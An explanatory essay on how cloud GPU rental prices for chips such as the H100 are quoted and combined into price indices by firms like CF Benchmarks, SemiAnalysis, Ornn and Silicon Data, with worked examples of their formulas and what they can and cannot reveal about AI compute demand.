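# What cloud GPU prices can and cannot show about AI compute demand and AI progress

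## What is bought when someone rents a GPU?

Cloud GPU prices are what customers pay to use AI chips in someone else's data centre. Sellers usually quote them by the hour, and since 2025 several firms have published indices of them. Investors, journalists and forecasters follow these indices for signs of how much computing the AI industry wants, and sometimes of how capable AI is becoming. What the indices can show depends first on what customers get for their money, which varies more than a phrase like "the H100 price" suggests.

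### The chip and the hour

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but the design also suits neural networks, whose computation is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Companies use GPUs for training AI models and for inference, which means running the trained models for users.

Most published price series cover Nvidia chips, which come in named generations. The A100 belongs to the Ampere generation, the H100 and H200 to Hopper, and the B200 and B300 to Blackwell. The GB200 and GB300 combine Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's general-purpose processor, usually in a rack of 72 GPUs. The cloud company Crusoe already lists the next generation, Vera Rubin, on its price page.

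Newer chips calculate faster and have more memory. A chip's memory limits the size of the model that fits on it. The memory figures below for the H100 and later chips come from a seller's price page, VESSL AI's *What you pay for, before what it costs*. The rates come from *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* and are what Amazon Web Services (AWS) charged in the United States, until the October 2026 update, for machines reserved in advance for a fixed period.

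| Chip | Generation | Memory per GPU | AWS rate per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Ampere | 40 or 80 GB | $1.48 or $2.21 |
| H100 | Hopper | 80 GB | $5.19 |
| H200 | Hopper | 141 GB | $5.97 or $6.87 |
| B200 | Blackwell | 192 GB | $12.36 |
| B300 | Blackwell | 288 GB | $14.04 |
| GB200 | Blackwell, in a rack | as B200 | $10.58 |

A GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for one hour, but sellers seldom rent out the larger chips singly. McDougall, Scott and Sankaralingam (2026), who propose a different way of billing in *Agora*, describe the standard unit of sale as a machine, or node, with eight GPUs. The per-GPU rate is then the machine's hourly price divided by eight.

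In an example bill from AWS, a customer reserves four H100 machines for 48 hours in March 2025, a total of 192 machine-hours or 1,536 GPU-hours. At $31.464 per machine-hour, the reservation costs $6,041, or $3.93 per GPU-hour. The customer shuts the machines down an hour early but still pays for the full 48 hours. A commercial operating system adds $347, bringing the total to $4.16 per GPU-hour, about 6% above the quoted rate.

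Dividing a machine's price by its number of GPUs also obscures what else the renter gets. DoiT's *AWS EC2 p5.48xlarge*, a listing of AWS prices from mid-2026, puts the eight-H100 machine at $55.04 an hour, or $6.88 per GPU. AWS's single-H100 machine also costs $6.88 an hour. But the larger machine has 192 virtual processors, or 24 per GPU, compared with 16 on the smaller one, and its GPUs are wired together.

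At a flat hourly rate, a GPU also costs the same per hour however much work it does. McDougall and colleagues ran 321 configurations of language models on a single machine with eight B200s and measured how heavily each one used the hardware. Use of memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves in and out of the GPU's memory, was 45 times higher at the 95th percentile than at the 5th. Much of that spread came from short jobs that left the GPUs idle for most of the rental.

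### Who sells, what they sell and who buys it

The largest sellers are the hyperscalers, which are general cloud companies, chiefly AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius mainly rent out AI chips and tend to advertise lower prices. Marketplaces such as Vast.ai mostly list machines that other people own.

The most flexible product is on-demand capacity, which the customer can start and stop at will and the provider does not take back. Hyperbolic, a GPU cloud, lets customers end an on-demand rental at any time and, with rare exceptions, keeps the hourly rate fixed until the rental ends. Interruptible capacity costs less because the provider can reclaim it at short notice. It suits work that can save its progress and resume. Reserved capacity commits both sides for a period, which may be two days at AWS or several years at a neocloud. Larger commitments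 often have no posted price. VESSL AI, for example, quotes a price for each cluster based on the chip, number of machines and term.

The fullest account of who buys what comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys cloud companies and their customers. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from April 2026, divides the market by length of commitment:

- Short-term rental covers on-demand, interruptible and contracts under three months. In many cases this is residual capacity, what a provider has left after filling its contracts, although Runpod and Lambda have made a business of it. McDougall and colleagues place developers' experiments and uneven inference loads in this flexible part of the market.
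- Mid-term contracts run from three months to about three years. Smaller AI laboratories and companies built around AI products buy mostly at one to three years. SemiAnalysis regards the one-year contract as the most sensitive gauge of shortage, since large buyers spill over into it when their own capacity runs out.
- Long-term deals last four or five years, and the big AI laboratories dominate them. A single deal may cover 50 to 100 megawatts of computing, equivalent to roughly 24,000 to 48,000 GB300 GPUs. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the contract and resells the capacity to a laboratory, because lenders trust the hyperscaler's credit.

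According to SemiAnalysis, most rental value is in negotiated contracts, whose prices rarely appear in any public database. The firm gives no percentage, and it has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells contract-price data and arranges some deals itself. However, CoreWeave's accounts are consistent with the claim. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, customers generally buy on multi-year "take-or-pay" contracts, which averaged about five years and require payment whether or not the customer uses the machines. At the end of 2025 the company had $66.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, compared with $5.1 billion of revenue earned that year. OpenAI alone had committed up to about $22.4 billion, and Meta up to $14.2 billion, according to third-quarter results published on Business Wire. *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity* (Gerut, 2026) reported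 that the backlog of contracted revenue had reached $104 billion by August 2026.

CoreWeave is only one company, and comparing its multi-year backlog with a single year's revenue overstates the gap between them. McDougall and colleagues found that nine of the ten providers they surveyed sold some form of committed capacity alongside on-demand, but they warn that price lists can't be used to work out how much providers earn from each product. So I would not put an exact number on the contract share, though it seems likely to be well over half.

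### The same chip on different terms

Two customers can both rent an H100 and get quite different things.

The network matters most to anyone training a large model, because the job runs across many machines that must constantly exchange results. AWS connects its H100 machines at up to 3,200 gigabits per second. Someone running a small model on one GPU doesn't need such a fast network, but pays for it if the machine includes it. The hardware around the chip can also affect the price. AWS offers the same H200 in two kinds of machine, and in Ohio one costs 15% more than the other.

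Location affects the price by a similar amount. In AWS's advance-reservation list, an H100 costs $5.19 an hour in Virginia and $4.72 in London or Tokyo. Security adds a smaller premium. A B200 costs about 4% more in the AWS regions built for US government work than in the ordinary ones.

Providers also set different minimum purchases, and a low price per GPU-hour is little help to a customer who needs one GPU but has to rent many. AWS rents single H100s, while VESSL AI rents its clusters in whole eight-GPU machines and its GB300s in racks of 72. SemiAnalysis reports that some of the largest neoclouds stopped selling single machines in early 2026.

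Prepayment makes a contract more expensive at the same hourly rate, because the buyer loses the use of the money paid early. SemiAnalysis assumes in its contract prices that the buyer pays 25% in advance for terms of three months or more. At $2.35 per GPU-hour, the one-year rate it reported for March 2026, renting 64 H100s for a year would cost about $1.32 million, with about $330,000 due before the rental starts.

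Reliability is harder to price. CoreWeave sells monitoring that finds failing machines and replaces them before they stall a job, which is worth a lot to a customer whose training run occupies thousands of GPUs. On a marketplace, reliability depends on the machine's owner. *NVIDIA H100 pricing*, a guide by Vast.ai's rival Thunder Compute, found nine verified Vast.ai hosts a day offering H100s in August and zero to two a day in November. McDougall and colleagues caution that the gap between neocloud and hyperscaler list prices partly reflects differences in reliability, networking and service guarantees.

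### One H100 by length of commitment

Customers who commit for longer pay less per hour. To see what that means in money, start from $4.20 an hour, the median on-demand rate across 16 providers in Thunder Compute's guide. Suppose that committing for one year takes 30% off and committing for three years takes 50% off, both round numbers chosen for illustration:

| Commitment | Rate per GPU-hour | Total owed for one GPU | Use at which it beats on-demand |
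|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.20 | only the hours used | – |
| One year | $2.94 | $25,800 | above 70% of hours |
| Three years | $2.10 | $55,200 | above 50% of hours |

The last column explains much of the discount. An on-demand customer pays only for the hours used, while a customer with a one-year commitment pays for all 8,760 hours in the year. A customer who would use the GPU less than 70% of the time pays less on demand, provided the on-demand price does not rise and a machine is available.

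The three-year customer also takes on the risk that prices fall. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a history of H100 prices in which one-year contracts cost $2.50 to $3.10 in early 2024 and $1.50 to $2.00 by August 2025. Someone who signed for three years at the start of that period would have seen new customers pay far less by the end of it. The seller gets steady income that it can borrow against. A three-year rate therefore includes a guess about future prices, not just today's price with a bulk discount.

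Actual discounts are about this size, though they vary between sellers and over time. In SemiAnalysis's price history for January 2026, the midpoint of the one-year range was 32% below the midpoint of the on-demand range. A month later, on-demand H100s had sold out, so there was no on-demand price to compare with. AWS's *One Year EC2 Instance Savings Plans are now available* (2025) advertised savings of up to 40% on one-year plans for H100 and H200 machines. Google Cloud's *GPU pricing* shows nearly identical discounts on four much older chips, about 37% for one year and 55% for three, which looks like company policy rather than the result of four separate markets.

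Discounts for long commitments can be misleading when they are calculated across many sellers. If the sellers that quote long-commitment prices differ from those that quote on-demand prices, part of the gap reflects differences between sellers rather than the length of the commitment.

### Two meanings of "spot"

The spot price of oil or copper is the price for immediate delivery, as opposed to a contract for later. But when cloud companies sell a "spot instance", they mean capacity that is cheap because the provider may interrupt the rental and take it back.

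People who write about GPUs use "spot" in two senses, and sometimes the same firm uses both. In the name of SemiAnalysis's Spot-Contract Composite Index, "spot" refers to the current market price, as it does in commodity trading. But when SemiAnalysis reports customers fighting to pay $14 an hour for B200 "spot instances" at AWS, it means interruptible machines.

Confusing the two meanings of "spot price" can produce large errors. The nearest thing to an immediate-delivery price for an H100 at AWS is the on-demand rate of $6.88. In the same region in mid-2026, DoiT listed interruptible H100s at $2.07 to $6.80, depending on which group of data centres held them. A headline about "the spot price of an H100" could refer to any of these prices. Below, "immediate-delivery price" refers to the spot price as traders use the term, and "interruptible" refers to the spot price as cloud companies use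 it.

### From a posted number to a claim about AI

People who cite GPU prices as evidence about AI usually infer the market price from a posted price, demand from the market price, and capability from demand. Each inference requires an assumption that the price alone is not enough to establish.

A list price is what a seller asks for, which can differ from the transaction price a buyer actually pays. List prices indicate the market price only if they track transaction prices. If most of the money is spent through private contracts, list prices may track only the smaller part of the market, and with a delay.

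A change in GPU prices shows a change in demand only if supply did not cause it. In SemiAnalysis's account of early 2026, both supply and demand contributed. The one-year H100 rate rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, which the firm attributes mostly to demand, especially for AI agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code. It also reports that higher memory prices raised server prices, which led some operators to delay or abandon new capacity.

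The inference from demand to capability is the least direct. Companies may rent more GPUs because models can now do more valuable work, because more people have started using existing models, or because investors have given AI laboratories more money. SemiAnalysis lists fundraising by Anthropic, OpenAI and newer laboratories among the sources of demand for GPUs, and a laboratory can spend that money on chips well before it has a better model.

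## How is a GPU price index calculated?

A price index turns many prices into one number. To publish one for the H100, a firm must decide which prices to collect, how to make them comparable, how much weight to give each seller, and what to do with a price that looks wrong. These decisions can change the published figure as much as a real change in the market can.

### Posted prices, surveys and trades

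Posted prices are the easiest to collect. GetDeploying, a website that compares cloud providers, takes the median (the middle value) of each provider's prices for a chip, and then the median of those medians. The *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a design from the London benchmark company CF Benchmarks, also uses posted on-demand prices, which the company's software would retrieve every hour. The index covers neoclouds and marketplaces but leaves out the hyperscalers.

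However, SemiAnalysis reports that posted prices often change only after contract prices have moved. For its one-year H100 index, the firm therefore surveys more than 100 neoclouds, buyers and sellers each month and publishes the 25th to 75th percentile range of prices. It checks the answers against transactions, including a few that it arranges itself.

The single prices that SemiAnalysis quotes from this survey match the midpoint of the range. For March 2026, the range was $2.00 to $2.70 and the quoted price was $2.35. The midpoint may differ from what the typical buyer paid, since half the buyers could have paid $2.10 or less without changing either end of the range. The firm does not publish how many contracts are behind each month's range, or whether a contract for 10,000 GPUs counts for more than a contract for 64.

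The Ornn Compute Price Index is calculated from completed trades, according to ICE and Ornn. ICE (2026), the exchange company that owns the New York Stock Exchange, plans to list futures on the index and describes it as "built only from printed transactions". Ornn's *The Financial Infrastructure for the AI Economy* likewise says the index uses "real trades" instead of scraped offers, surveys or estimates.

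Using trades improves an index by excluding offers that nobody accepted. But a customer who starts an on-demand machine normally pays the posted rate, so the trade price is the same as the list price. An index made up mostly of such trades would show which posted prices attracted customers, but not what large buyers negotiate in private.

Silicon Data (2025) launched a daily index of H100 rental prices in May 2025. The index uses prices from various rental platforms and adjusts each one for differences in the machine and its location. According to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*, it measures the price of on-demand rentals from neoclouds. CME, a large derivatives exchange operator, plans to list futures on the index.

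| Index | Prices used | How the publisher combines them | Filters and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GetDeploying | Posted | Median per provider, then across providers | Medians limit the effect of extreme prices |
| CF Benchmarks (draft) | Posted, on-demand, no hyperscalers | Average of all listings, with a 25% cap per provider | Excludes providers after large moves; no smoothing |
| SemiAnalysis one-year contract | Monthly survey | 25th to 75th percentile range | Checks against transactions |
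| SemiAnalysis hourly composite | Prices from clouds and marketplaces, plus the survey for the H100 | Weighted average, with more weight on hyperscalers | Rejects large jumps; blends survey data in gradually |
| Ornn | Completed trades | Not stated | Not stated |
| Silicon Data | On-demand prices from neoclouds | Not stated, after adjustment to a standard H100 | Not stated |

### A full calculation

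The CF Benchmarks document is the best one to work through because it contains the complete formula. It is dated 28 July 2026 and labelled "Version 1.0", but according to its disclaimer, it is a draft for internal discussion that the company's oversight function has not approved, so the final rules could be different.

Each hour, the company would do the following:

1. Collect on-demand prices for the H100 SXM, the version of the chip used in multi-GPU servers, from a panel of 15 providers. Convert them to dollars per GPU-hour and remove duplicates. On marketplaces, use only machines that the operator has verified. If a price was not retrieved this hour, reuse the last one for up to 24 hours.
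2. Average each provider's listings. This average serves only for the checks in the next two steps.
3. Exclude any provider whose average has moved by more than 33% since the last time it passed the checks.
4. Find the median of the remaining providers' averages, and exclude any provider more than 60% above or below it.
5. If fewer than five providers are left, publish the previous index value again.
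6. Otherwise, average all the remaining listings. Each listing has equal weight, except that no provider may supply more than 25% of the total. Any weight above that goes to the other providers in proportion to their number of listings.

The last step is a weighted average, where q is the price of a listing and w is its weight:

Index = (w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …)

If no provider has more than 25% of the listings, every weight is 1. Otherwise, each listing from a provider with more than 25% gets a weight of 0.25N ÷ n, where N is the total number of listings and n is the number from that provider. Each listing from the other providers gets a weight of 1 + E ÷ U, where E is the number of listings above the 25% cap and U is the number of listings from those other providers.

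For example, a marketplace might have 60 listings at $2, and four neoclouds might have 10 listings each at $3. There are 100 listings in total, so the cap is 25. The marketplace exceeds it by 35, so each of its listings gets a weight of 25 ÷ 60, or about 0.42. Spreading the excess over the 40 neocloud listings gives each a weight of 1 + 35 ÷ 40, or 1.875. The weighted sum is $50 from the marketplace plus $225 from the neoclouds, and dividing it by 100 gives an index of $2.75. Without the cap, the index would be $2.40.

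Now suppose customers rent most of the marketplace's machines and only five of its listings remain, still at $2. No provider has more than 25% of the 45 listings now on the market, so the index is the plain average. That is (5 × $2 + 40 × $3) ÷ 45, or about $2.89, up 5% even though nobody changed a price.

The cap delays this effect. While the marketplace has at least 14 listings, its weight stays at 25% and the index stays at $2.75. The index begins to rise once fewer than 14 remain. The 24-hour rule adds another delay because the draft does not distinguish between a price that the software failed to retrieve and a machine that has left the market. Under a literal reading of the rule, an H100 rented at noon could remain in the index until noon the next day.

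A rise of this kind can be informative, since a new customer does find fewer cheap machines. But the index would rise in the same way if owners took their machines offline or the marketplace operator withdrew their verified status, and you can't tell from the index alone which happened.

It also gives sellers a way to influence an index without changing what they charge. In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, asked what would stop a provider from moving a settlement index by directing capacity onto or away from a venue that supplies the data. CME's planned contracts each cover 730 GPU-hours, roughly one month of one GPU, so the 14-cent increase in the example would be worth about $101 per contract. CME would settle its contracts against a different index, but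 the sum gives an idea of the incentive for someone holding thousands of them.

The draft's 25% cap on each provider's weight isn't a firm limit, because CF Benchmarks applies it once and does not check again after redistributing the excess. Suppose a marketplace has 60 of 100 listings and four neoclouds have 20, 7, 7 and 6. Capping the marketplace at 25% and redistributing its excess weight raises the largest neocloud's share from 20% to 37.5%. Repeating the calculation until every provider was at or below 25% would solve this.

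Second, the index gets prices for 13 of its 15 providers from a single platform, Shadeform. If that feed failed for more than a day, only Runpod and Vast.ai would remain, and the index would freeze because it needs at least five providers.

### Counting listings or counting sellers

The number of listings is a poor measure of a seller's capacity. CF Benchmarks counts each distinct configuration, region or machine as a separate price. A neocloud that rents out thousands of H100s in one region at one rate may therefore supply a single price, while a marketplace supplies one for each small owner's machine. As a result, the weights partly reflect how sellers organise their price lists.

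An index can instead count each seller once. SemiAnalysis does this in its hourly composite, before applying weights, and GetDeploying does it with medians. The table below applies four methods to the same five sellers. In the last column, the marketplace keeps its 60 listings but cuts its price by 10%.

| Method | Starting index | Marketplace falls to 5 listings | Marketplace cuts its price to $1.80 |
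|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all listings, no cap | $2.40 | $2.89 | $2.28 |
| CF Benchmarks' capped average | $2.75 | $2.89 | $2.70 |
| Average with one price per seller | $2.80 | $2.80 | $2.76 |
| Median per seller, then across sellers | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |

Counting each seller once removes the false rise in the second column of prices, but using the median also hides the real price cut in the last column. The index would stay at $3.00 until at least two of the neoclouds also cut their prices, and then it would fall all at once. An average would reflect the first cut immediately, but it would also change if a single seller listed a wrong price.

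None of the four methods accounts for how many GPU-hours each seller rents out. Those figures would make better weights, but sellers don't usually publish them. SemiAnalysis partly makes up for this by giving hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces, because hyperscalers are much larger businesses.

SemiAnalysis does not disclose the size of that extra weight, which can change the average a lot. Suppose we add AWS to the five sellers at its on-demand rate of $6.88. The average rises from $2.80 to $3.48 if every seller counts equally, and to $3.97 if AWS counts double. Both are reasonable estimates of what an H100 costs, but they differ by 14%, and a reader could not work out from the published index which weights SemiAnalysis used.

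### When a real price rise looks like a mistake

Price feeds contain errors. A provider might enter $30 instead of $3, or list the price of an eight-GPU machine as the price of one GPU. CF Benchmarks would remove such errors with the 33% limit rather than by averaging prices over several days, because it wants the index to be suitable for trading and wants anyone to be able to reproduce it from current prices.

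But the 33% limit can exclude a real price rise as well as an error. In the five-seller example, where the index is $2.75, suppose one neocloud really raises its price by 40%, from $3 to $4.20. If CF Benchmarks accepted the new price, the index would rise to about $2.98. Instead, it excludes the neocloud, which leaves four sellers, one fewer than the minimum, so the index stays at $2.75.

The neocloud can return to the index only when its price is within 30% of the median for the remaining providers. Since that median is $3, it would have to cut its price to $3.90 or less, or wait for the median to rise to about $3.23. Suppose the other three neoclouds raise their prices to $3.24 over the following month. The index stays at $2.75 until the last of these increases brings the excluded neocloud back within the 30% limit, then jumps to $3.11 in a single hour.

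CF Benchmarks plans to tell licensees whenever the index freezes. Someone who sees only a chart could not distinguish a freeze from a period of stable prices, because both appear as a flat line.

With more providers the index would keep running, but a price increase could lower it. If a fifth neocloud joined the original example with 10 listings at $3.50, the index would be about $2.83. If that neocloud then raised its price by 40% to $4.90, CF Benchmarks would exclude it and the index would drop back to $2.75.

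The speed of the increase also matters. A neocloud that raises its price from $3 to $3.60, and then to $4.20 an hour later, stays in the index. The increases are 20% and about 17%, both below the 33% limit, and the final price is 40% above the median, within the 60% allowed for a provider that is already in the index. A neocloud that went from $3 to $4.20 in one step would be excluded, because that 40% increase exceeds the 33% limit.

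A provider can exceed the limit without changing its prices. For example, a provider with two listings, at $2 and $4, has an average price of $3. If the cheaper machine sells out and its old price expires, the average rises to $4, an increase of 33.3%. CF Benchmarks would then exclude the provider until the gap with the median closed.

The draft does not test the rule on past data, so it is unclear how often the rule would remove genuine prices. In normal conditions, few providers probably change their rates by a third in one step, so most of the prices it removes may well be errors. However, SemiAnalysis explains that neoclouds tend to leave on-demand prices unchanged for long periods and then change them abruptly, depending on how full their machines are. Large genuine jumps seem most likely in a severe shortage or glut, when people most want to know how prices are changing.

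A seven-day average, by contrast, would capture a real increase, but take a week to show it fully. A one-day error would also stay in the index for a week, at a seventh of its original size. A week's delay is much less of a problem than a missing price rise for a forecaster looking at monthly trends, but it could be serious for a trader whose contract settles on a particular day.

### Old prices and blended prices

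The hourly composite from SemiAnalysis has a similar safeguard, which the firm calls a circuit breaker. If a provider's price jumps implausibly, the firm rejects the new price. If a provider's data is missing for an hour, the firm reuses the last accepted price for a limited time. The firm does not publish how large a jump must be for it to reject a price, or how long it will reuse an old one.

Reusing old prices prevents false movements in the index. Suppose the data feed from our $2 marketplace fails for three hours. With one price per seller, dropping the marketplace would raise the index from $2.80 to $3.00 until the feed returned, as if the market had briefly tightened. Carrying the old price forward keeps the index at $2.80, but if the marketplace really changed its price during those three hours, the index would show the change late.

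The published description is less clear about what happens after the circuit breaker rejects a price. If SemiAnalysis treats a rejected price like a missing one, the neocloud that went from $3 to $4.20 would stay in the index at $3 for a while, whereas the CF Benchmarks method would remove the provider altogether. The description also doesn't explain how a genuine large increase eventually gets into the index.

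SemiAnalysis states that providers entering or leaving should not "mechanically" move the index. One way to achieve this is to measure price changes only for providers present on both dates being compared, but the firm does not disclose whether it does this.

SemiAnalysis's choice of providers may make its index more volatile than the market as a whole. Among other criteria, it favours sources whose prices have changed in the past over those with a static list price. If half of all sellers raised their prices by 10% and half kept them fixed, an index containing only the first half would rise by 10%, though the average increase across all sellers would be 5%. It makes sense to leave out price lists that nobody maintains, but a price can also stay fixed because the seller has decided not to change it.

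For the H100 only, the composite also includes the contract survey. The survey is monthly and the index is hourly, so SemiAnalysis moves gradually from one survey result to the next to avoid a sudden jump in the index. If the survey price rose from $2.00 to $2.30 and the firm spread the increase evenly over 30 days, the survey part would rise by one cent a day. After 15 days it would be $2.15, even if no one was signing contracts at that price.

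So the hourly changes in the survey part do not show how contracts changed from hour to hour. The survey part may also lag behind contracts, because the firm cannot start moving towards a survey result until it has that result. The firm does not publish how long the blending takes or how much weight the survey has compared with the other prices.

The H100 composite combines contract prices from a survey with market prices, while the A100 and B200 composites use only market prices. Some of the difference between the H100 and B200 composites' movements could therefore come from the contracts.

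### What counts as one H100?

CF Benchmarks handles differences between machines mainly by restricting which prices it includes. It uses only on-demand prices for the H100 SXM, and divides the price of a machine with several GPUs by the number of GPUs. It doesn't adjust for a fast network or an expensive location.

Silicon Data tries to adjust for such differences. According to 鲍's *像对冲原油一样对冲算力？*, a Chinese news report on the planned futures, the firm counts more than 50 configurations of the H100. Its chief executive, Carmen Li, says the firm converts each day's prices to those of a "base" H100 before calculating the index.

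Suppose an H100 with a fast network rents for $3.30 an hour. If the network adds 10% to the price, the equivalent price for a basic H100 is $3.00, and if it adds 15%, $2.87. The firm might estimate the premium by comparing machines that differ only in their network, but such pairs may be hard to find when sellers also differ in reliability and support.

The right adjustment can also change over time. Suppose more companies want to train large models and the price of the machine with the fast network rises to $3.60, while a basic H100 still costs $3.00. A firm that kept deducting a 10% premium would record a price of $3.27 for the basic chip, so its index would rise even though the price of a basic H100 had not. Updating the premium would avoid this, but changes in the index would then depend partly on how and when the firm updated the premium.

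Shanghai Metals Market (SMM, 2026) takes the same approach much further. Its daily index for China, launched in September 2026, combines five or more kinds of chip, including Nvidia's H100 and A100 and Huawei's Ascend 910B. SMM converts each into a "Standard Computing Unit" equivalent to an H100. An A100 that rents for 8 yuan an hour costs 20 yuan per unit if it counts as 0.4 of an H100, but 16 yuan if it counts as half. The appropriate ratio depends on the task, because the chips differ in memory as well as speed. SMM's prices also include value-added tax and are for whole servers, so they can't be compared directly with the American indices.

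An unadjusted index is easier to interpret, but its average price rises when more of the listings come with fast networks, even if each kind of machine costs the same as before. Adjustment is probably better when the mix of machines is changing quickly, provided that the publisher reveals enough for others to check it.

### Missing details about trades and weights

Silicon Data gives few details of its method in its launch announcement. It names the kinds of difference it adjusts for but not the size of the adjustments. It also doesn't list the rental platforms or their weights, or explain how it handles unusual prices or missing data. CME describes the index as covering only on-demand rentals from neoclouds, but doesn't give a formula either.

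Silicon Data reports using 3.5 million price observations, but that doesn't necessarily mean the market is large. Software that recorded 400 listings every hour would collect about that many in a year, even if the prices never changed and nobody rented the machines. The number of independent sellers included on a typical day would be more useful for judging the index.

On its website, Ornn gives no calculation rules and does not say which venues the trades take place on, how many trades there are, or what happens on days with no trades, which could be common for some chips.

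Ornn's index could depend heavily on how it weights trades. Suppose the only trades in a day are one customer renting a single H100 for an hour at $3 per GPU-hour and another renting 64 for a month at $2 per GPU-hour. The average price is $2.50 if each trade counts equally, but almost exactly $2.00 if each GPU-hour does, because the second customer bought about 47,000 GPU-hours. Counting trades equally would also make the index easier to manipulate, since a few very small rentals could offset a large one.

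It is also unclear which kinds of rental the index combines. ICE describes the prices as "live-traded spot prices", which suggests immediate delivery. *Investing in Ornn*, from lead investor a16z crypto, describes an index that spans regions and contract durations. Both descriptions could be accurate if Ornn publishes a separate series for each duration. But if it averages different durations together, a shift towards longer, cheaper contracts would lower the index even if the price of each type of contract stayed the same.

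Ornn may also have a conflict of interest. Galaxy, another investor in the company, writes in *Backing Ornn* that Ornn runs a platform on which neoclouds offer GPU capacity to customers. Neither Galaxy nor Ornn states whether trades on that platform enter the index. If they do, Ornn has a business interest in some of the sales it uses to calculate the price. Commodity markets have dealt with similar conflicts by separating the people who calculate a benchmark from those who trade. Ornn may have done the same, but it describes no such arrangement on its site.

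The CFTC has asked about many of these gaps. It notes that some indices depend at least partly on rates that providers set themselves, and that the remaining trades take place on venues that a few participants run or dominate. It asks how much trading and how many contributors an index should have, whether anyone has audited the transaction data, and whether any existing price series is reliable enough to settle a futures contract.

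CME had hoped to launch its futures on the Silicon Data indices in early October 2026, but Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that CME would not have regulatory approval by then.

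## Why do indices for the same chip disagree, and how much trading lies behind them?

In mid-October 2026, the hourly rent of an H100 was $2.74 by one measure and $3.53, or 29% more, by another. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that the lower figure came from an index of completed rentals at neoclouds. The higher figure was the median of 36 on-demand rates advertised by 34 providers.

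The article does not name either publisher. Ornn is a plausible source for the lower figure, since it says its index uses completed trades. If so, Ornn's index gives larger rentals more weight and adjusts prices that are unusually far from the rest, two details that are in the article but not on Ornn's website.

### Where the 79 cents come from

Timing explains very little of the gap. The transaction index dates from the afternoon of 16 October, and the advertised median, a provisional figure for the week of 12 to 18 October, was recorded that evening. The transaction index had fallen by only 1.8%, or about 5 cents, over the previous week.

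The type of seller may explain some more of the difference. The transaction index covers only neoclouds, while the advertised rates may include some hyperscalers. But adding four expensive hyperscalers to a list of neoclouds would move the median up only two places in the ranking, probably raising it by less than 79 cents.

The most important difference is probably how much each seller counts. The advertised median gives a small, expensive provider about as much influence as a large, cheap one, whereas the transaction index gives more influence to sellers that rent out more GPU-hours. Suppose there are five sellers, and customers mostly choose the cheap ones:

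| Seller | Posted rate | Share of GPU-hours rented |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2.40 | 60% |
| B | $2.80 | 25% |
| C | $3.53 | 10% |
| D | $4.20 | 4% |
| E | $6.88 | 1% |

In the example, the median posted rate is $3.53 and the average price per GPU-hour rented is $2.73, almost exactly the two October figures, even though every customer paid the full posted rate. So the October gap doesn't show that customers were negotiating 22% off list prices, although some may have been. To measure discounts, a publisher would have to compare what each customer paid with the rate the same seller advertised for the same machine on the same day.

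Whether the transaction index showed H100 rents rising or falling also depended on the starting date. The index was down over the week but 4.6% higher than 30 days earlier.

### Different sellers and different products

Other pairs of H100 prices are much further apart than the October pair. In November 2026, the median on GetDeploying was $7.89 for hyperscalers and $4.74 for neoclouds, a premium of about two-thirds. This premium depends heavily on who measures it. *Silicon Data GPU Rental Index*, an unofficial guide to that firm's data from around mid-2026, gives about $7.40 for hyperscalers and $2.60 for neoclouds, a premium of 185%.

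The two sources' figures differ by only 7% for hyperscalers, but GetDeploying's figure for neoclouds is 82% higher than the guide's. Neocloud prices rose somewhat between the two dates, but surely not by that much. The guide's neocloud series includes open marketplace listings, which would lower its figure, and GetDeploying may put those sellers in a separate category. There are only a few hyperscalers and publishers agree on which companies they are, but "neocloud" is a much looser label that two publishers can apply to quite different sellers.

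GetDeploying's median price across all H100 providers was $3.98, below its medians for both neoclouds and hyperscalers. The median of two combined lists always lies between their separate medians, so the overall figure must include data that the group figures leave out.

The overall median most likely also includes a third group of cheaper sellers, such as marketplaces. Suppose three hyperscalers charge $7.00, $7.89 and $9.00, and five neoclouds charge $3.50, $3.98, $4.74, $5.20 and $6.00. Add five marketplaces that charge between $2.00 and $2.80. The median of all 13 is the seventh-lowest price, $3.98, although the neocloud median is $4.74 and the hyperscaler median is $7.89. Or the overall figure might include interruptible or reserved machines while the group figures cover only on-demand ones. In either case, the $3.98 is the median of a mixture of sellers or products, and it could fall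 simply because more marketplaces joined the site.

Prices for the same chip can vary more between products, such as on-demand and interruptible rentals, than between sellers. In mid-2026, an on-demand H100 at AWS cost 3.3 times as much as the cheapest interruptible one in the same region.

Price gaps between sellers also multiply with price gaps between products. In July 2026, the highest H100 price across different trackers was roughly eight times the lowest. Hyperscalers charge between 1.7 and 2.8 times as much as neoclouds, depending on the source. If neoclouds discount interruptible machines as deeply as AWS does, a hyperscaler's on-demand price would be between 5.5 and 9.5 times a neocloud's interruptible price. Prices can therefore range eightfold even if no seller charges eight times as much as a rival for the same product.

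### Two routes to $2.63

Differences in level matter little to someone who only wants to follow changes, as long as the indices rise and fall together. In late May 2026, two H100 indices moved differently. According to the unofficial guide, Steve Hou, head of research at Silicon Data, posted a Bloomberg chart comparing his firm's index with Ornn's. Ornn's had jumped to about $3.20 and then dropped to $2.63, while Silicon Data's had risen gradually to $2.64.

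This second-hand account comes from a guide that clearly favours Silicon Data, concerns a chart chosen by a Silicon Data employee, and doesn't include Ornn's explanation. But the basic facts are specific enough that they are probably right. The guide adds that news stories about falling GPU prices at the time were following Ornn's index, which had just fallen by 18%. In Hou's view, his firm's data showed no "dramatic swings".

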